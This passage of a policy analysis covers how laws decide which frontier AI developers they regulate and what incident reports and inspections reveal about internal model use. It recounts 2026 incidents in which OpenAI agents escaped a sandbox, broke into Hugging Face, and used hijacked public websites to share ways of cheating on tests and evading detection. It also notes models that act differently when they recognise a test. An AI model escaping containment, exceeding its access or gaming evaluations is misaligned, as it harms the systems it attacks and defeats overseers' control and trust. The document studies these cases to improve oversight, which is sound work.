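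The compute thresholds themselves have a weaker basis. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when the Biden administration adopted that threshold in 2023. It was meant to cover the next generation of models, and no experiment had shown that models become dangerous at that level. Researchers who want international limits on training disagree about where the danger begins. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a specified level. Those levels span a thousandfold range, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

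Verification is also still mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical way to check that those figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Cloud companies hold records that could confirm some of the figures.

### How a compute threshold goes wrong

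Efficiency gains let developers build capable models below the compute thresholds. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which it reports had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, a sixth of GPT-4's compute and a third of the EU threshold. V3 still performed about as well as the leading closed models at the time on many benchmarks.

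The largest developers keep using more training compute, so a fixed compute threshold also catches more models each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. Maldonado writes that Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them will be ordinary by then, so a regulator with a few dozen evaluators could spend most of its time on models that no longer need special attention, while a small, efficient model that does need it goes unexamined.

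A reasoning model works through a question at length before it answers, and often does better with more time. This computing happens after training, so it doesn't count toward training-compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the main thresholds in advanced economies and finds that none of them covers computing at the time of use.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024 that beat many larger frontier models at mathematics and coding. Microsoft researchers estimated that it has about 100 billion parameters, though the estimate may be wrong. A model of that size would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than eight times as many as the trillion-parameter model in the example above.

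Reasoning models also make training compute harder to count. Developers once spent about 99% of it on pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 observers thought later stages took 10–20%, and many expected that share to grow. Caputo (2025) warned that rules built on the predictable growth of pretraining would work less well if companies moved away from it. Companies have continued to train very large models, so the thresholds still catch the most obvious candidates, but they are a weaker guide to a model's capability than they once were.

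A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. A recital of the AI Act counts the operations spent on generating such synthetic data, but the total can still fall well below the EU threshold. If the trillion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a new model with 100 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 6 × 10^23. The total is about a quarter of the threshold, although training the original model took 1.2 × 10^26. The new model wouldn't match the original in everything, but Maldonado notes that models made this way inherit much of the larger model's behaviour.

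New York's original law dealt with part of this problem by covering smaller models that were derived from large ones and cost at least $5 million to build, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Legislators deleted that clause in the March 2026 amendments, when they adopted California's definition. Consistency between states has some value for developers, but New York's original rule was better.

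Ball and Ramakrishnan raise other questions about counting. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, do the repeated operations count? If a model keeps learning after release, does that count? If a covered model invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold, is the new model covered too? Legislators could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and a developer near the threshold would have good reason to prefer the answer that keeps it outside the rules.

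### Revenue, spending and capability

California uses revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million before they passed SB 53. Revenue is easy to audit and shows which developers can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a model as capable as any on the market and have only the lighter duties.

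Spending is a better guide to what a company is trying to build. A Michigan bill described by the Reason Foundation has no compute threshold and would instead cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, which the developer can rebut, or designation by the Commission | None |
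| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Michigan's House Bill 4668 | At least $5 million spent on one model | At least $100 million spent in the past year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | None | More than $1 billion a year spent on research and development of general-purpose AI |

A capability test would address the danger directly. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose contributors come mostly from Chinese companies and institutes, also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed compute threshold.

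If a law covers models based on their capabilities, somebody has to test a model before the law applies to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring them under regulation. That could leave governments worse informed than they are now. A capability test works better as a second step, once a rule based on compute or spending has obliged the developer to test.

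Lawmakers also have to choose between a relative and an absolute test. Maldonado would keep the category to the few most advanced models, and the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities likewise moves as the best models improve. A relative test makes sense for discovering new risks, which will probably appear first in the most capable models. It makes much less sense for known risks, because a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. A law meant to control known dangers needs a fixed threshold for each, even if hundreds of models eventually cross it.

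### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law regulate companies rather than individual models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current year. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a safe financial product can become dangerous at any time if the bank behind it fails.

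Some risks don't come from a single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm that a company guarded badly, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. The company might hold one very capable agent that knows little biology and a weaker model that knows dangerous biology, and the two could be riskier together than apart. Dozens of small models working as a team might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them reaches the rules' threshold.

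This approach also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. A law that requires a report for each new model must specify whether a small change to the weights or the surrounding software qualifies. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, regardless of what it called its models. It would also report between those intervals whenever it made a decision likely to produce a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

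A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and banking regulators know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers, an attempt would be obvious. SB 53 already counts the combined revenue of affiliated companies.

They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. A spending threshold of $1 billion would not cover a small laboratory that distilled a dangerous model cheaply. They admit they have no very good answer to this beyond investing heavily in society's defences.

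Bommasani and colleagues had concluded the opposite a month earlier, calling generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". Their objection applies more to a test of total revenue or staff numbers, which would catch a large retailer with a minor AI project, than to a test of spending on frontier research. For now, the two approaches would catch mostly the same companies, because so few developers make the largest models.

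SB 53 already combines model-based and company-based rules. Training one large model brings a company under the law, but many of its duties, such as managing the risks of internal use and protecting employees who report dangers, concern how the company behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step. Adding their spending test as a second way to qualify would cover a company that spent heavily but kept its training runs just under 10^26 operations. Keeping the compute test would still cover a very large run by a company below the spending threshold.

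### Developers outside the EU

A developer anywhere in the world comes under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models when it places one on the EU market. That means supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A recital gives APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as examples of ways to do this. Most providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, who keeps their documents and deals with the AI Office.

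A company that trains a model in California or Shenzhen and never supplies it in the EU has no such duties, however capable the model is. The Act's definition also excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The AI Office therefore has the most power over companies that want European customers.

Those companies can leave the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The Llama 3.2 licence denied people living in the EU and companies based there any rights in those models, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Leaving may be easy for a developer with little business in Europe. For a large company that makes a tenth of its worldwide turnover in the EU, the maximum fine would equal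 30% of a year's EU sales. Few companies would give up a tenth of their turnover to avoid paperwork, but they might if the Commission demanded changes they would have to make worldwide. Europeans would then lose the product but still face some of the danger, such as cyberattacks launched from other continents.

**Open weights published abroad** are harder to deal with. If the developer lets Europeans download the model as part of its business, the AI Act applies and the AI Office can send requests and impose fines. It may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office, customers or assets in Europe. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a business that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. That gives officials somebody to hold responsible, but it may be a small firm that knows almost nothing about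 how the original developer trained the model. (A separate test applies to companies that modify a model.)

Officials can download and examine the weights of any open model without anyone's permission. In 2025 CAISI tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers. Officials can also publish their results and warn businesses in their territory, but they cannot tell from the weights alone how the developer tested the model.

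### China's draft export controls

China's government proposes to control exports of some of these models. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026).

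The proposed bans would cover software that uses AI to generate malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Technology that uses AI to help find security flaws would need a licence.

What matters for the other items is how the technology leaves China. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a ministry spokesperson explaining the rules for restricted models:

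| How people abroad get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Not covered |
| A lightweight version running on the user's own device | Not covered |
| A local installation abroad | Covered; needs a licence |
| An installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| A new open-source release | Covered, but eligible for an automatic licence |
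| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Exempt |

From 16 October until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The company must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

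The Chinese government will therefore learn who receives its companies' technology, something no Western government can reliably learn about open models. But the main items on the registration form do not include safety tests, and the automatic licences suggest that officials don't intend to stop most open releases. *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's published answers to questions, also says that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies.

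China's domestic filing rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and its draft export controls exclude access through an API. A Chinese company that offered a model only to users abroad, and only through an API, would fall outside both. Foreign governments would have to regulate it as a seller in their own markets.

### Testing whether the line is in the right place

A threshold is well drawn if it covers the dangerous models and few harmless ones. Checking this requires testing models on both sides of the line. According to Barnett, a training threshold is effective only if advanced models still need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the line are not dangerous. CAISI or the AI Office could test the second condition by taking a sample of models from just below the threshold, including distilled ones, giving them plenty of computing time for each answer,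 and comparing their biological and cyber capabilities with those of covered models. If several matched the covered models, the line would be too high, or compute would be the wrong measure. If most models above the line showed no dangerous capability even after thorough testing, the line would be too low.

The first condition is harder to check. Developers might learn to spread a large training run across many small clusters, each below the size that officials monitor. An authority would need to compare chip purchases and data traffic with the runs that companies report, and a persistent mismatch would mean it was missing some runs.

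The EU's procedures should produce evidence of both kinds of mistake. Each successful rebuttal would identify a model that the threshold caught unnecessarily, and each designation below 10^25 FLOP would identify one that it missed. But a low number of designations could mean either that the threshold missed few models or that the Commission did not look hard for them, so these figures need to be checked against independent tests.

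Such evidence is useful only if someone can then change the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using capability tests to adjust a compute threshold over time and letting regulators revise it quickly. The Commission can already change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators there removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust which developers the law covers. That leaves only yearly recommendations from the technology department, which the legislature may ignore. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a middle course, in which legislators write a broad definition and an agency sets and updates the technical details.

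After every serious incident, regulators should also check whether the law already covered the developer. SB 53 covered OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A lower compute threshold would have made no difference, because the gap was in the law's definition of an incident.

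## What reports and inspections reveal about training and internal use

Even when the law covers a developer, officials may know little about what happens inside it. Supporters of mandatory disclosure think regular reports will show which companies take dangerous risks. Supporters of inspection expect companies to leave the worst problems out of their reports, either to hide them or because managers have not heard about them. The incidents of 2026 are the first good test of these views, because companies, journalists and outside researchers have since established much of what happened and who knew about it.

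### What officials learn at each stage

The EU's rules let regulators see more of how a company trained a model than California's do. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, the technical documentation must include where the training data came from, how the company selected and cleaned it, and how much computing and energy the training took. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also describe its evaluations and their results. The AI Office receives these documents only if it asks for them, and must keep them confidential.

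The public gets only a summary of the training content. In the Commission's template, companies list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. This mostly helps copyright holders who want to know whether a company used their work. The summary would not show whether the company removed papers on making viruses more dangerous, which matters much more to an official concerned with biological weapons.

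SB 53 does not require developers to report on their training data or total compute. Another California law, AB 2013, requires them to publish a general description of the data used to train the generative AI products they offer to the public, but it does not apply to a model used only inside the company.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, including the results of their risk assessments, by the time they release the model. California requires a public summary instead. In both cases, officials mostly see the company's own account of the tests it decided to run.

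A company may describe its security honestly and still be wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the isolated environment from which its agents escaped. If its security leaders had written an honest report in June, they would probably have called that environment secure.

| Subject | What the EU's AI Office can get | What California gets | What usually stays private |
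|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Detailed documentation on request, plus the public summary | A general public description of the data behind released products | The data itself |
| Compute | Notice that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and the total on request | No figure | Plans for future training runs |
| Test results | A confidential report by the time of release, and more on request | A public summary | Full records of the tests |
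| Security | A description of the protections | A public description of how the company protects unreleased weights | Known weaknesses and security logs |
| Internal use | A description of how the company uses a model that it is releasing | A confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Which models exist, what they may do and what they have done |

California's quarterly summaries should reveal the most about internal use, but the law does not specify what they must contain or how much companies must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to its released models and "in some cases internally", where a model might get around human oversight. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San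 Francisco news site. Companies submit the summaries confidentially to Cal OES, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they are.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model that stays inside the company

California's law expressly covers internal use, but the EU's AI Act may not. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiries into that summer's break-ins as the first test of the Act's limits. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents.

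The case against coverage starts with Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a developer that never released a model would not be a provider. Article 2 does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned for its agents to leave the laboratory.

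The case for coverage relies on other parts of the same law. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. A recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a company's products and do not affect anyone's rights, but under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own.

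The Commission's 2025 guidelines could widen the Act's reach further, because they treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, before and after release. This might matter for OpenAI. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents from a second internal model broke into the company's own systems on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI unveiled in September, but its later training was different. If both models came from the same pretraining run, the Commission could argue that the July break-in was part of Astra's development and therefore covered by the Act. OpenAI could reply that the internal model was a distinct model it never intended to release.

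The Hugging Face attack gives the Commission another argument, because one of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, although the version in the tests had reduced safeguards. But the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

The research exclusion fits the testing of an experimental model fairly well, but it fits much less well when staff use an unreleased model every day to write code for the company's products, since that is no longer only research. The Act may therefore apply more clearly to routine internal use than to the experiments that caused the summer's incidents. Legislators probably did not intend this, and they could correct it by applying Article 55 to any systemic-risk model from the start of training.

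### What a report on internal use could contain

Jacob Charnock and three co-authors proposed a detailed report in April 2026, in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. It would cover any model that does sensitive work for its developer, such as writing training code or generating data for a successor, even if the public can also use that model. They want four kinds of information:

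- Capabilities, such as how internal models differ from public ones, how well they do on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- Usage, including what the models work on, whether they run for minutes or days without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations, such as monitoring, and whether the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards.
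- Governance, which covers who may use the models, what they may not do, and how the company responds when a model behaves badly.

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The public would see a summary, while regulators and trusted outside experts would get the details. Charnock and colleagues accept that some answers could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. They also worry that news of one company moving its computing power into automated research could push its rivals to do the same.

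They suggest that companies start by answering four questions: how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply, what bad behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, and what proportion of changes to the training process human experts review. The last question is especially useful because an inspector could check the company's answer, such as 90%, against its records.

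A company can truthfully answer questions about its safeguards without revealing a problem. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that went wrong. The company could have described its monitoring accurately without mentioning this gap. To reveal such gaps, a report would have to list where each safeguard does not apply.

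Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders cannot easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They still think companies have little reason to mislead, because the written record could be used against the companies later. That deterrent is weak if nobody outside the company ever finds out what happened.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The company said that AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, that it did not know which model they used, and that it had informed law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as responsible. A week later it added that the more capable one was an internal research prototype.

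OpenAI's technical report shows that some of its staff had seen warning signs much earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test, which they allow to continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
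| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident | OpenAI's security leaders, who do not grasp that the agents are working together |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | The public and law enforcement, but not whose agents were responsible |
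| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its statement | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public learns of the earlier warning signs |

Some OpenAI staff therefore knew of a problem about seven weeks before the public heard of the attack. The responders on 27 June recognised that the agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not see the significance. If a regulator had asked those leaders on 6 July whether any agents were out of control, they might honestly have answered no. An inspector who could read the alerts and talk to the on-call staff would have had a better chance of finding out.

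No American law required OpenAI to report the attack. California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, Mission Local reports. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it did not qualify because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

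The EU's duty to report serious incidents may not have covered the attack either, because the AI Act defines such incidents mainly by the harm they cause, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explained the definition for high-risk systems but did not cover reports on general-purpose models. The code of practice partly fills this gap by setting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on severity, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

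If these deadlines had all run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, none would have guaranteed that officials heard before the public. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. New York's 72 hours, which will apply from 2027, would have ended on 23 July, the EU's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. But if the deadlines had run from the unauthorised internet access on 26 May, even California's would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the break-in. What counts as an incident therefore matters much more than how many days the company has to report it.

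Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by the time it told the public, although it could not yet identify the attacker. OpenAI later said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. A report linked by Euractiv indicates that OpenAI also notified the EU, but it is unclear whether this happened before OpenAI's public statement.

### METR's investigation

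OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the attack but set the limits of their investigation. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

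The investigators' review covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first warnings in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They could explain what the agents had done but could not judge whether managers should have stopped them.

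*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying that METR's access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion and that such groups have to protect their relationship with the company. This does not make METR's findings unreliable. Its report was detailed and embarrassing for OpenAI, and no government body had published anything comparable. But an investigator with legal powers could have chosen the dates and asked about the managers.

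### The German wiki

Another incident became public only because outsiders went looking for it. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI agents had taken over a little-used German programming wiki. Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to share ways of cheating on tests and avoiding detection. The moderator began deleting the pages in June. Independent researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale, found the activity in late August.

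Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before and kept it quiet. The researchers suspected that staff knew even earlier, because the agents stopped abruptly after people apparently linked to OpenAI visited the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September but has not said when it found out. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

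SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI put the Hugging Face attack through its normal security process, but saw the wiki as another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research. That is partly reasonable, since the agents stole nothing from the wiki and nobody has demonstrated serious harm. But a regulator trying to prevent the next attack would have wanted to know that agents were cooperating on public websites in May.

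SB 53 did not require a report on the wiki, but it is less clear whether EU rules did. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the code of practice sets deadlines for reporting cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, and that the incident fits neither category well. OpenAI filed a report anyway, perhaps to be safe. Filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

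The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had the report but refused to say when it received it, so the public cannot tell whether that was before Reuters published its story. There is also no sign that American officials knew. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI in writing whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. If OpenAI had already filed its report with the Commission by then, its legal duty to report had given European officials information that members of Congress had requested without success.

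Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* described further websites on 9 September. The next day, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. The volunteers could read the messages but usually could not tell which company was running the agents, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the wiki. Public websites thus gave outsiders some evidence of internal tests, but identifying who was responsible required the developers' logs.

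Other companies were also slow to disclose serious cases. Anthropic and Meta did not reveal that their models had gained access to outside organisations' systems until OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that a version of Mythos escaped from an isolated system, but a researcher had challenged the model to do so, according to KQED. The two companies may not have discovered the later-disclosed cases until the scandal prompted them to search. Even so, their earlier silence was poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

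In September, OpenAI said it was "past time" for standards on reporting such incidents and promised its own framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. A company framework could make reports more consistent, but a legal definition that included near misses would also bind developers that would rather not report.

### How much access inspectors need

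*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors miss serious flaws if they can only question a model and read its answers, because they cannot try every possible question. Auditors with "white-box" access also have the weights, so they can study what happens inside the network or train the model further to bring out abilities it does not normally show. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to the documents, code and data that explain how the company built the model.

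The events at OpenAI support the last of these proposals most clearly. Staff saw an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. That information was in the company's security records and in the memories of the people on call, and questioning the model, or even studying its weights, would not have revealed it.

Developers now sometimes give outsiders this kind of access. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let METR examine their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risk across several companies. These inspections go much deeper than those most outsiders could get in 2024, but each company can still refuse future ones.

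Governments get uneven access too. CAISI and the UK's institute have tested unreleased models and safeguards under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to its cybersecurity features, but that the Commission's four or five meetings with Anthropic had not covered access to Anthropic's models. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would get access to Anthropic's Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August.

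Since August the AI Office has been able to demand that access, but so far it is publicly known only to have sought written information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

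### Models that recognise a test

Deeper access also matters because models behave differently in different settings. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. An inspector who tested only the public product would have learned little about the version inside the company.

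A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. A good result would then show only how the model acts when it thinks it is in a test. A bad result is still informative, because a model that misbehaves in a test will probably misbehave elsewhere too. Some models cheat even in ordinary tests. LawAI cites a METR report that found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

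Inspectors can partly avoid this problem by studying how a model has behaved during real work, which it is less likely to treat as a test. They can also read the reasoning that many models write down before they act. But Nolan reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. Regulators may therefore need to rely more on records of what models did, and less on tests or written reasoning.

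### How many people can check

Reading those records takes staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 on its AI safety team (two more than Stan's figure) and 34 on its regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

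The UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to do anything, but it said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, which gives it more technical capacity than the EU AI Office's safety team. This contrast suggests that legal power and expertise do not always go together. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 does not show how deeply the agency examined each model.

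Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is clearly right for inspections. Three people spent six days investigating one incident at one company and still left important questions unanswered. A team of 38 could do several investigations of that size each year but could not watch every large test at every developer.

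AI could help inspectors analyse more evidence. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. But the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. A regulator that depends on developers' models might have the same problem, and would also have to send those developers confidential evidence about themselves or their rivals.

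### Models that developers have not released

The largest gap may concern models that only company staff have used. One was the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and the company never meant to release it, so no launch would have prompted a public report. Company staff use other models much more widely before release. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Mythos late in the model's development. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model for bad behaviour before that wider use began.

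The Hugging Face attack showed that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI says the pause has caused significant costs and delays to its research. But the company itself decides what evidence of safety it needs before it resumes training.

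If companies don't release their best models, laws that apply at release won't cover them. California should still receive summaries of the risks from using these models internally, and the AI Office may claim authority over them. But delaying a release out of caution would give a regulator little reassurance, because staff might keep using the model for months to write code and train its successor.

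### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would come from comparing reports with inspections. Inspectors could pick several weeks at random, read the security alerts and agent logs from a few developers, and count the incidents that meet an agreed definition. They could then check these incidents against what each company had reported to the authorities. If the two nearly matched, regular reports with occasional checks would probably be enough. If inspectors kept finding serious incidents that the company had missed or left out, governments would need permanent access.

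During California's investigation, OpenAI admitted to far more losses of control than it had disclosed publicly. This is an early indication of what investigations can reveal, but it does not show what the company would have reported confidentially under a law that clearly required it.

A similar experiment could measure how much access inspectors need. One team would test a model through an API, while another would also have its weights, the company's records and time with the staff. If the second team found dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards that the first had missed, the case for deeper access would be strong. If the extra access added little, developers could reasonably ask to limit it.

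The legal dispute over internal models needs to be resolved. The AI Office could demand information about a model that OpenAI or Anthropic has never released, and the company could comply or challenge the demand before the EU's Court of Justice. A ruling would take time, so the Commission should meanwhile publish its own interpretation of the research exclusion.

Regulators could also publish the dates when a company's staff first noticed each serious incident, when the company told an authority, and when the public found out. They could delay publication if security requires it. The Commission already knows when it received the report on the German wiki and could start by publishing that date.

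## Legal limits on what American authorities can demand

An American regulator would need a legal basis to demand a frontier developer's security alerts, agent logs and weights. CAISI's testing agreements mostly avoid this problem, because a company can agree to inspections that the government could not impose. When officials compel a company instead, a court may ask whether a statute authorises them, and whether they are forcing the company to speak, searching its premises or taking its trade secrets. If a state makes the demand, the court may also ask whether it conflicts with federal law or burdens the national market. Congress can supply missing authority and decide how far states may regulate, but its rules must still respect the constitutional protections for speech, privacy and property.

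### An agency needs a statute

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and a president cannot add to them by executive order. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence, as the source of the necessary power. One section of the Act lets the president require reports and inspect records and premises to administer it. The Commerce Department had long used that section to survey defence suppliers.

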